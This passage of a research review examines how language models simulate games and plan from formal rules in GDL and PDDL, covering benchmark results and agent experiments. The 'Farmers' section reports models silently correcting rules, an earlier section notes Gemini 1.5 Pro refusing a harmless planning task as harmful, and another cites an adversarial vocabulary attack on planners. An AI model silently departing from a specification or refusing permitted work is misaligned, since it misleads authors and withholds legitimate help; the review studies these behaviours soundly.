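Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap scores for the same tasks were 0.995, 0.963, 0.865 and 0.808. The ban on explanations probably lowered Llama 3.3's scores the most, because the other three models can reason in hidden text before they answer.

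Listing every legal action is harder than applying one given action because the model has to test each candidate and miss none. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state exactly in 85% of cases but listed the legal moves exactly in only 15%, with an overlap of 0.78 between its lists and the correct ones. An agent needs only one legal action at a time, so listing them all demands more than play does, but some of the errors would matter in play. In the game battlebrushes, for example, models sometimes proposed diagonal moves, although players can move only in the four compass directions. The game's rule for legal moves refers to a condition called "adjacent", which other rules define elsewhere in the text.

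That kind of nesting seems to trouble the strongest model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score correlated at −0.53 with the depth of the most deeply nested rule for the next state, but at only 0.05 with the number of facts in a state. These correlations are exploratory, since the researchers examined 40 features on just 35 games. They chose those games from a pool of 86 for their extreme values on five measures, including the largest states, the best and worst scores in a pilot test, and the widest gaps between models. The averages therefore describe a deliberately varied set of games and may not hold for GDL games in general. Scores for single games move in steps of five percentage points, which implies about 20 cases per game.

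### How errors compound over several moves

If Gemini 2.5 Pro got each step right independently with probability 0.956, it would get five in a row right about 80% of the time (0.956⁵). The measured rate was 73.4%. The gap could come from errors compounding faster than independent mistakes would, or from having to derive the start state, which the longer task also includes. The results for other numbers of moves help to separate the two effects.

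| Moves from the start | 0.956ⁿ | Measured exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 91.4% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 70.3% |

Most of the shortfall appears after one move, and two small versions of checkers account for more than half of it. In both games, Gemini 2.5 Pro always gave the correct next state when the prompt supplied the state, but never when it had to begin from the rules. The cause is a peculiarity in how these games begin and has little to do with the number of moves. Without these two games, the five-move rate is 77.7%, compared with 78.6% predicted from single steps, so errors over five moves compound at roughly the rate expected if they were independent.

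After ten moves the model does better than the formula predicts. One reason is that a later move can overwrite a wrong fact. Another likely reason is that the model's errors cluster in particular games. It made no next-state errors in 21 of the 35. Suppose the success rate per step were 100% in half the games and 91.2% in the other half. The average would still be 95.6%, but after ten moves the model would be right in about 70% of cases rather than 64%. The average is therefore a poor guide for any particular game, since the model may be almost perfect in that game or fail most of the time.

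Some failures on longer tasks come from formatting rather than from tracking the state. On battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match rate after five moves was only 30%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100%. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that complex interactions in this game amplify early errors, but they also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly misplaced brackets while identifying the right facts. Misplaced brackets fit the scores better. The model's overlap score was also exactly 0.30, so every failed answer scored zero, as an unreadable answer would, and its exact-match rate was back up to 90% after ten moves.

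When the model also chose its moves, its exact-match rate fell by another eight points, even though it could pick simple ones. In chess, the rate fell from 65% to 10%.

How much compounding matters depends on how an agent works. An agent that writes a whole plan in advance has to predict every intermediate state, so the rates for longer sequences apply. If the agent instead receives the true state from the game after each action, its earlier prediction errors don't carry over, and the single-step rate is more relevant. Świechowski and colleagues recommend checking intermediate states for this reason.

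### Renaming everything in the rules

The researchers also repeated the five-move task with obfuscated rules, in which they replaced every name except GDL's reserved words. They used three kinds of replacement.

| Names in the rules | "cell" becomes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cell | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | AoinIj6 | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
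| Numbered placeholders | term12 | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated dictionary words | openvessel | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

When every name was gibberish, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got nearly two-thirds of the final states exactly right, but GPT-OSS 120B lost about four-fifths of its successes. Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild and conclude that strong models can reason from the rules without familiar words, which fits Gemini's results but not GPT-OSS's.

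Dictionary words were the worst replacement for all four models, though the differences for Llama 3.3 were not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the meaning that a word such as "openvessel" already has, which interferes with the role the rules give it. Random strings and numbered placeholders have no such meaning, but placeholders such as term12 and term13 look alike and may be easy to confuse. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the nine-point difference between original names and random strings was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but that is only weak evidence that the names made no difference.

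Names seem to matter more over longer sequences. When numbered placeholders replaced the names, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 9 points after one move and 18 after ten. Meaningful names may make it easier for the model to keep track of many facts at once, as they do for people, so these drops need not mean that it was recalling games from its training data.

### Farmers: when a model corrects the rules without saying so

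In the game farmers, players buy and grow commodities. Its GDL text lacks two common-sense rules, so a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any others they hold. The models often continued the game as if the missing rules were there, and the simulator marked their answers wrong.

The gap arises because GDL, unlike PDDL, keeps a fact only if some rule carries it forward. *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) gives the formal definition. If G is the set of rules, S the current state and A the players' moves, the next state is

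u(A, S) = { f : G ∪ S^true ∪ A^does ⊨ next(f) }.

This set contains each fact f for which the rules, the current facts and the moves together imply "next f".

The two checkers games contain a similar trap. Their start states list both black and white squares, but the rules keep only the black ones after the first move. Models often kept the white ones too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap scores after one move were close to 0.5, about what one would expect if its answers listed twice as many squares as they should.

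These answers are wrong for the question asked, because the prompt requested the "exact" game state, which the simulator computes from the text. An agent that believes it still has goods it has lost will make plans that fail. More worryingly, a model with this habit may also "correct" a rule that is unusual on purpose.

But the farmers answers are defensible. Whoever wrote the game probably didn't mean for a purchase to wipe out a player's other goods, and a human assistant might well have filled the gap in the same way. We would want an assistant to fill it if someone had described the game in ordinary English and left out the same detail. This defence is weaker for the white squares. They play no part in the movement rules, so keeping them doesn't repair the game, though it does no harm beyond the lost mark.

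The more serious problem is that the models corrected the rules silently. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the farmers rules contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules, but nothing in its simulation answers would have alerted the author to them. The experiment is partly at fault, because the prompt forbade explanations and left the model no way to raise an objection. The follow-up question also invited it to find something wrong, and a fair test would ask the same about correct rules. Still, when a program will run the text as written, it is more useful for the model to compute the literal result and report the suspected mistake separately, because a silent correction gives the author a prediction that the program will not match and hides the reason.

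*Repairing General Game Descriptions* treats repairing faulty rules as a task in its own right, using formal properties that a game should have. One of them, playability, requires that no sequence of moves ends in a state where play cannot continue. Farmers is playable despite its missing rules, so a playability check would probably not flag it, and someone would have to notice that the game behaves strangely.

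The renaming results suggest that the corrections do not come from what models know about farming and trade. If they did, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have done better at the farmers game once the names were replaced, but its exact-match rate after five moves was 30% with the original names, 35% with random strings, 30% with placeholders and 15% with dictionary words. In the two checkers games, the rate stayed between 0% and 5% throughout. The models may instead expect things to stay as they are unless a rule changes them, which is correct in PDDL and wrong in GDL. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 20 cases per game and the scores do not separate silent corrections from other mistakes. The model also does not make the farmers correction every time it could, since it predicted the next state exactly in 95% of single-step cases.

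### Illegal moves in Ludo and chess

Most tests outside GDL require the model to give one legal move instead of a complete state. For *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) built 480 positions by hand from Ludo, a race game in which a player moves one of their four pieces according to a die roll. They described the rules in prose and withheld the list of legal moves. The model answered with a piece's number, and a game engine checked whether that piece could move.

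| Model | Illegal-move rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% |

The study appeared in April 2026 but mostly tested small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. Their errors depended heavily on the situation. Qwen-Plus made almost no illegal moves in most categories, but failed in 43% of positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finishing square. Qwen 2.5 7B made no illegal moves when it rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already on the board.

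A low rate of illegal moves in Ludo is weaker evidence of rule-following than a high exact-match score in GDL. A model has at most four pieces to choose from, so it can often pick a legal one by luck. Ludo is also so widely played that the models' training data almost certainly included its rules, so a legal move doesn't show that a model applied the rules in the prompt.

Chess has far more possible moves and has been tested on newer models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran matches between models available in February 2026. Each model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. It had up to three retries per turn after an illegal or badly formatted move, and a fourth failure lost the game. The two Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude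 Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was to leave the king in check.

Openings are the most familiar part of chess, so the late errors might reflect reliance on memory. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, using 500 positions of each of three kinds. The most familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, less familiar ones came from ten random legal moves by each side, and the least familiar came from placing pieces at random.

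| Illegal-move rate, lowest reasoning setting | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who simply applied them should not do so much worse in unfamiliar positions. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Pleiss and colleagues counted unreadable answers as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers and nearly half of its apparent illegal moves. But the pattern persisted when they scored the moves in a different notation. Random placement may also put the king in check more often, which leaves fewer legal moves.

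The low reasoning setting also matters, because GPT-5 made fewer illegal moves when the researchers let it reason for longer. It then used an average of about 17,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on a random position, compared with 3,400 on a familiar one. The low-setting results therefore show how well models quickly apply rules they learned in training. A model with the rules in its prompt and time to work through them might do considerably better.

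### Rules in disguise and rules that change

In August 2026, Rada and Lisý rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe without changing the underlying game, in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of a tic-tac-toe board. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total becomes 30.

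With high reasoning effort, most models played about as well as before. On the harder version, Gemini 3 Flash chose an optimal move 99.5% of the time, the same as under the standard rules, and GPT-5 mini improved from 92.2% to 97.1%. The older GPT-OSS 120B fell from 90.1% to 77.9%, and GPT-5 nano from 88.0% to 78.5%. The models often named the hidden game in their reasoning, so they may have translated the new rules into familiar ones. This is a legitimate way to apply equivalent rules, but it would fail if the new rules were deliberately made slightly different.

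*Absurd World* (May 2026) tests that situation with scenarios that violate real-world expectations but are logically coherent and easy for people to solve. Models did especially badly when the altered rules changed how scoring worked. Models also did worse with worked examples in the prompt than without them, perhaps because the examples interfered with applying the stated rules. The paper's explanation for the scoring failures concerns models that do not reason before answering, so the result may not extend to reasoning models.

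Models can follow a game's rules correctly and still play poorly. In Ludo, even the models that almost never made illegal moves chose the same move as a search program less than half the time. Rada and Lisý found a similar gap among stronger models at Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random but lost all ten against a program that searched ahead.

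## Experiments on producing whole plans from a formal specification

Writing a whole plan is a stricter test than choosing one legal action, because the model must choose every action before it sees any result. In the usual experiment, the prompt contains the PDDL domain and task files, or the same content in prose. The model returns a list of actions, and VAL or a similar validator checks it.

### PlanBench and the early failures

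Researchers at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks, in 2022. Its best-known part has 600 tasks in Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. Each task has three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 actions. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) described these tasks to GPT-4 in plain sentences, and VAL accepted its plans for 210 of them. A worked example in the prompt did not help, and one that gave the state after every action raised the number of accepted plans only to 214.

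GPT-4 did far worse when the names in the tasks were disguised. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the original names with misleading English words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 tasks in this form and none when random strings replaced the names. It seemed to be writing sequences that resembled plans about blocks, without working out what the rules allowed.

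Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, found similar results with PDDL in the prompt. They gave 160 tasks to 20 models, and the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced 27 valid plans. A classical planner, a search program that reads PDDL directly, solved 138.

The first large improvement came with models that reason at length before they answer. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 within a week of its release.

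| Tasks solved out of 600, no worked example | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Among older models, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery tasks even when the prompt explained which disguised word stood for which original. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt them because it flagged the request as harmful, perhaps because of words like "attack". The newer o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 actions.

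Some current models solve nearly all of PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97% over four of the benchmark's task sets, two of them with disguised names. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on the 600 Mystery tasks: 82.0% for GLM-5, 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was probably run with little reasoning, since the older GPT-5 has solved disguised Blocksworld tasks from a much harder set.

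### 360 new tasks in eight domains

Corrêa and colleagues built that harder set by generating 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Because all the tasks were new, they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

The prompt contained the domain and task files, two solved tasks from other domains, and a checklist. Under the checklist, the model had to use only the domain's own actions, with the right number of parameters, and make sure that every action was applicable and that the plan ended in a goal state. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

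The study first appeared in 2025, and a version from May 2026 added newer models.

| Tasks solved out of 360 | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an established planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the planner, which is close to a tie, and with random strings the planner solved three more than Gemini. This is still a large change from Vyas and colleagues' result, in which the planner solved five times as many tasks as the best model.

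The totals also depend on which domains the researchers chose. GPT-5 and LAMA finished one task apart, but their strengths were very different.

| Tasks solved out of 45 | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random strings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
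| Floortile (painting a floor pattern) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

Without Spanner, LAMA would lead GPT-5 by 189 to 160. Without Rovers, GPT-5 would lead by 191 to 170.

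Spanner is hard for LAMA because of how such planners search. LAMA explores states in an order that depends on their estimated distance from the goal, which it calculates using a simplified task where actions add facts but never remove any. In the simplified vault game, the hero never stops being in the hall, so the hero can break the door (which adds the fact that the vault is unlocked), enter, take the gem and put it down in the hall without walking back. This takes four actions, close to the true minimum of five. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, checked one estimate of this kind in three domains and found an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan.

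In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path to a gate, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. In the simplified task a spanner never wears out, so one seems enough for all the nuts. Picking up more therefore doesn't improve the estimate, and the worker can't go back for any left behind. A person would see at once that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks.

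### Sokoban, Rovers and very long plans

The classical planners still outperformed the newest models in Sokoban, Rovers, Miconic (45 tasks to 36) and Transport (33 to 30).

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Unlike in the vault game, one careless push can make the task unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes apparent. Monti (2026), in *SokoBench*, tested reasoning models on simplified Sokoban puzzles and found that they did worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Giving them PDDL tools, including a solver, helped only modestly, which suggests that the models struggle partly with keeping track of positions.

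The Rovers results are harder to explain. The tasks involve up to 29 vehicles that collect samples, take images and send back data, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,194 actions. The models may fail to track which vehicle can do what.

The 2025 models produced several valid plans of more than 500 actions, so length alone does not explain their failures. If errors were independent, a model would need to get each action right with a probability of about 0.9986 to have even a 50% chance of producing a valid 500-action plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted single GDL states correctly 95.6% of the time, and 0.956⁵⁰⁰ is less than one in a billion. Predicting a complete state is a different task from choosing an action, but the gap is so wide that the long plans probably follow a repeating pattern. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up always works.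 This takes at most four actions per block and hardly any search. Sokoban has no such pattern, which may be why much shorter Sokoban plans fail.

The models also use far more computing power than planners. LAMA ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory. The GPT-5 runs cost about $100, which is inexpensive for a one-off experiment, but anyone who already has the PDDL files could run a planner for almost nothing. On the 600 small PlanBench tasks, a planner took about a quarter of a second per task.

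### What obfuscation measures

GPT-5 solved fewer tasks in every domain when random strings replaced the names. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total fell by only nine tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues describe it as the one model of the original three that obfuscation did not severely affect. Its losses in some domains were partly offset by gains in others. It solved 14 fewer Miconic tasks and 13 fewer Childsnack tasks, but nine more in Spanner and seven more in Blocksworld. Meaningless names can't make the logic easier, so some of the gains may be luck, since each model had only one attempt per task. Some may also come from longer reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks.

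Corrêa and colleagues report that models can still recognise an obfuscated domain. Renaming leaves the structure intact, so Blocksworld still has four actions in two pairs that undo each other, and a fact that is true only when the hand is empty. A model that recognises this pattern can recall the usual method and translate it into the new names. As with the disguised tic-tac-toe, this is a fair way to solve the task, but it means that a high obfuscated score does not show how the model would do with rules it has never seen. The 360 new tasks came from eight existing domains, whereas a game designer who writes a specification usually has their own rules.

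Debnath and colleagues tested partial renaming by replacing a growing share of the predicate and action names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 67.5% with the original names to 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The shortest plans were the same throughout, so the drop came from the names or from sampling error, which is considerable with 40 tasks. Some of the drop may not reflect worse planning, because the validator also rejected plans in which the model miscopied an action's name, and a limit of 2,048 output tokens left little room for the extra reasoning that unfamiliar names seem to require.

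Some names may confuse models more than random strings do. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Zhu, 2026) used a language model to search for vocabularies that make other models fail. The resulting names cut planning performance by over 70%, even for robust planning systems, although the models still showed some understanding of the domain. Świechowski and colleagues' GDL results suggest this too, since unrelated dictionary words did more harm than gibberish. An ordinary author wouldn't choose names to confuse a model, but might well reuse a familiar word in an unusual sense, for example by calling a door "locked" when the hero can walk through it.

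### What a valid plan does not guarantee

A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists. Language models are neither. Running VAL on a model's output makes the combination sound, because VAL discards every invalid plan, but not complete. If Gemini 3.1 Pro fails on a task, the task may still have a solution. The same is true when a planner runs out of time or memory, and the best planner left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved. But if a planner searches every possibility without finding a plan, it has proved that none exists.

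The difference matters when an author has written an unreachable goal by mistake. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues added an impossible requirement to 100 Blocksworld tasks. o1-preview identified 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan that could not work for the other 54. When random strings replaced the names, it identified only 16 of the unsolvable tasks and also declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible. Current models may do much better, but the 360-task study does not test this.

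Corrêa and colleagues also tested only satisficing planning, in which any valid plan counts, however long, so the five-action and eight-action plans for the vault would be equally good. Finding a shortest plan is harder. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, Claude 3.5 produced a valid plan in 65.0% of cases but a shortest plan in only 47.0%. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 94.0% and 91.3%. All of these tasks have a single agent, complete information and actions whose outcomes are certain.

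### The same task in PDDL and in prose

None of the scores above shows whether the formal notation itself helps a model. To measure that, researchers need the same tasks in formal notation and in English, with the same information in each. They usually produce the English versions by filling in templates, so the rule for `move` in the vault game might become "The hero can move to a room if a doorway joins it to the hero's room and its door is not locked."

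Valmeekam and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4 in 2023. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues made it for several models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024).

| Valid plans | PDDL | Template prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld, no example | 17.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld, one example | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4, Logistics, one example | 14.0% | 14.0% |
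| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Logistics, one example | 43% | 48% |

Prose did at least as well as PDDL in every row, and about twice as well or better for GPT-4 in Blocksworld. PlanBench's creators therefore usually report scores from prose prompts. These models had presumably been trained on much more English than PDDL, and PDDL's disadvantage seems to shrink in stronger models. When Zhang and colleagues added a prose description to the PDDL files, Claude 3.5 improved from 65.0% to 80.2% and GPT-4o from 53.3% to 55.0%, while DeepSeek R1 stayed at 94.0%. However, R1 had little room to improve, and a second description can help simply by repeating the rules.

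In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, however, Huang and Zhang (2024) found that models planned better the closer a task description was to PDDL. They described the same tasks in three styles of English, from a nearly word-for-word rendering of PDDL to something a person might say. But the natural versions also left out facts that a reader could infer, such as that the hand is no longer empty after it picks up a block. The advantage may therefore come from stating every precondition and effect, which careful prose can also do.

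These comparisons cover models only up to early 2025, and none includes the same task written as ordinary program code. The benefit of formal notation in the prompt is unmeasured for current models.

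## Experiments with agents that act step by step in a checked environment

An agent that acts one step at a time, instead of writing a whole plan first, can look at the real state and change course, but it can also do damage before anyone has seen its plan. If a program checks each action, researchers can distinguish four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example in the vault game |
|---|---|
| Disallowed action | The hero tries to enter the vault while it is locked |
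| Goal missed | The agent ends the run with the gem still in the hero's hand |
| Impossible goal pursued | The owner wants the gem in the hall and the vault locked again, and the agent keeps trying |
| State never inspected | The agent tries to unlock the door without checking that the hero has the key |

An agent that never inspects the state may still succeed, if it keeps track of everything correctly.

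### Fifty tasks with a hidden judge

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured all four failures. Their agents saw only prose, while every action was checked against a hidden PDDL model. The results therefore describe the agents' behaviour but don't show how well they would read a formal specification.

The 50 tasks come from five domains. Three are standard: Blocksworld, Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages) and Gripper (a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms). The researchers wrote the other two. In LoadBalancing, the agent assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity. In Hospital, it moves patients between beds, and every transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks range from 2 to 63 actions. In the standard domains, the researchers replaced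 the objects' names with random strings to make it harder for a model to recall a known plan, but kept the meaningful action names.

Each model worked in two modes. Offline, it read the description and returned either a whole plan, which VAL checked, or a statement that the task was unsolvable. Online, it used tools. Some calls returned the goal, the list of objects, the requirements of each action or the current state, without changing anything. Other calls performed actions. A successful action returned only an acknowledgement, so the agent needed a separate call to see the new state. The agent used a final call to declare that it had reached the goal or that the goal was unreachable.

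One disallowed action ended the run. The researchers chose this rule because, in a real hospital or data centre, an action with an unmet precondition could be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. A misspelt tool or object name only returned an error. The instructions warned the agents about the rule and advised them to check the state when unsure. The agents also had a hidden limit on calls, but it was high enough for them to check the state before every action of a shortest plan.

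This rule is harsher than those of most games, where an illegal move usually has no effect or uses up a retry. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a more forgiving rule would favour the online agents.

### Why acting need not be harder than planning

The study includes a short proof that for every offline planner there is an online agent that does at least as well. Suppose a planner P reads the description of a task and returns a plan π. The online agent works as follows:

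1. It makes c looking calls, which return enough information to reconstruct the description.
2. It runs P on that description internally, with the same random choices, and gets the same output.
3. If the output is a plan, it carries out the actions in order and declares the goal reached. If the output is "unsolvable", it declares that instead.

The simulator is deterministic and starts from the same state that VAL uses, so if the plan π is valid, its actions can be executed in order and the final state meets the goal. A correct claim that the task is unsolvable also remains correct. If P's output is wrong, P scores zero, and the online agent cannot score lower.

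The only other condition is that the agent does not run out of calls:

c + |π| + 1 ≤ K,

where |π| is the number of actions in the plan and K is the limit. In this benchmark c is 4, and K is 20 or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is larger. The eight-step key plan for the vault would take 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 calls, well within the limit. Every successful offline plan in the experiment also met the condition.

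If an online agent does worse than an offline planner built on the same model, the environment did not make the drop unavoidable. The cause must be how the agent software presents the task, what the agent looks at, or when it commits to an action. The proof doesn't show which of these is responsible. It shows only that some agent could plan first, not that a model will do so when it is told to make one tool call at a time.

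### How the runs ended

All four models did worse online. The table compares two offline results with ReAct, a common design in which the model writes brief reasoning, makes one tool call, reads the result and repeats.

| Solvable tasks completed | Offline, direct answer | Offline, best of six methods | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
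| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

The widest gap, 77.5% against 40.0%, somewhat overstates how much scores fall when models act step by step, because 77.5% is the best result from six prompting methods. The drop from a direct answer to ReAct, the simplest method of each kind, is 5 to 17.5 points. The estimates are also rough because there were only 40 solvable tasks and one run per method. The 95% intervals for GPT-4o's best scores are 65–90% offline and 25–55% online.

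The researchers deliberately tested only non-reasoning models, because the prompting methods and agent designs under test were invented for them and reasoning models already do some of the same work internally. The rates therefore do not describe agents built on the frontier models of 2026. Those models plan far better offline, but this experiment does not measure how much of that ability they keep when they act.

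The online study also tried adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews every proposed action and every claim to have finished. The published rates, pooled over the four models, give this breakdown for solvable tasks:

| How the run ended | ReAct | ReAct with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 23% | 19% |
| Disallowed action | 67% | 66% |
| Goal missed | 9% | 0% |
| Out of calls | 1% | 15% |

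The critic seems to have stopped agents from finishing too early, but they then used up their calls without reaching the goal. The critic barely affected disallowed actions, perhaps because it had only the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state. Adding a memory of lessons from malformed calls did not improve on ReAct for any model either.

Disallowed actions were the main problem offline too, where 46–64% of plans contained one, depending on the prompting method. Only 2.5–9% of plans were executable but missed the goal. Some weaker models produced such plans more often. When Flash-Lite answered directly, 45% of its plans were executable but only 25% reached the goal.

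### Acting without looking

The agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. An average run contained 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never queried the state.

Checking the state before acting would have exposed most of the disallowed actions, but the agents' failure to check does not explain them on its own. Nothing in these worlds changes unless the agent changes it, so an agent with a perfect memory would never need to check. The offline planners could not check and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents are overconfident. In their account, the agents commit to one action at a time, before they have a complete plan, and rely on beliefs about the state that they rarely check. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A direct test would show some agents the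 new state automatically after every action and see whether their disallowed actions became rare.

The 7.3% figure also counts any look at the state, whether or not the agent needed the information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) proposes a finer check for agents that use tools. Each task lists the facts that an agent must establish before an action with real consequences, such as a refund. A program then replays the run and checks that the agent obtained those facts, about the right customer or object, before it acted. An agent can fail this check even when the refund is correct. An equivalent check in the vault game would require the agent to see holding(key) before it calls `unlock`, which is more useful than requiring it to look at any part of the state.

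### Goals that nobody can reach

The ten unsolvable tasks are slightly modified versions of solvable ones. One Logistics task has no truck in the destination city. The goal of a Blocksworld task is a tower that loops back on itself, and a LoadBalancing task requires more capacity than a server has.

The models correctly identified the task as impossible in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), with similar rates offline (22 of 240) and online (10 of 120). More than half of the offline successes came from a single Gripper task in which the robot can never pick up a ball. Only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks ended with a claim that the task was impossible. Online, about nine in ten of the missed cases ended with a disallowed action, so an ordinary failure count would classify them as precondition errors and would not show that the goal was impossible.

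*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found the same weakness in the early reasoning model o1-preview, which wrote a full plan for 79% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks when the names were random strings. Newer models do better, but how much better depends on why the task is impossible. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan for 400 impossible requests.

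| Impossible requests refused | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Tool removed | Unavailable image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-5 on contradictory constraints, which a model can often spot by comparing two parts of the request. It did much worse when a tool was missing, perhaps because it had to work out that the remaining tools could not do the job. Most of the unsolvable PDDL tasks are more like the missing-tool cases, because the request makes sense on its own and is impossible only because of what the actions can do. However, a language model judged the GPT-4o and GPT-5 answers, without a formal model of the actions to settle whether each case was impossible.

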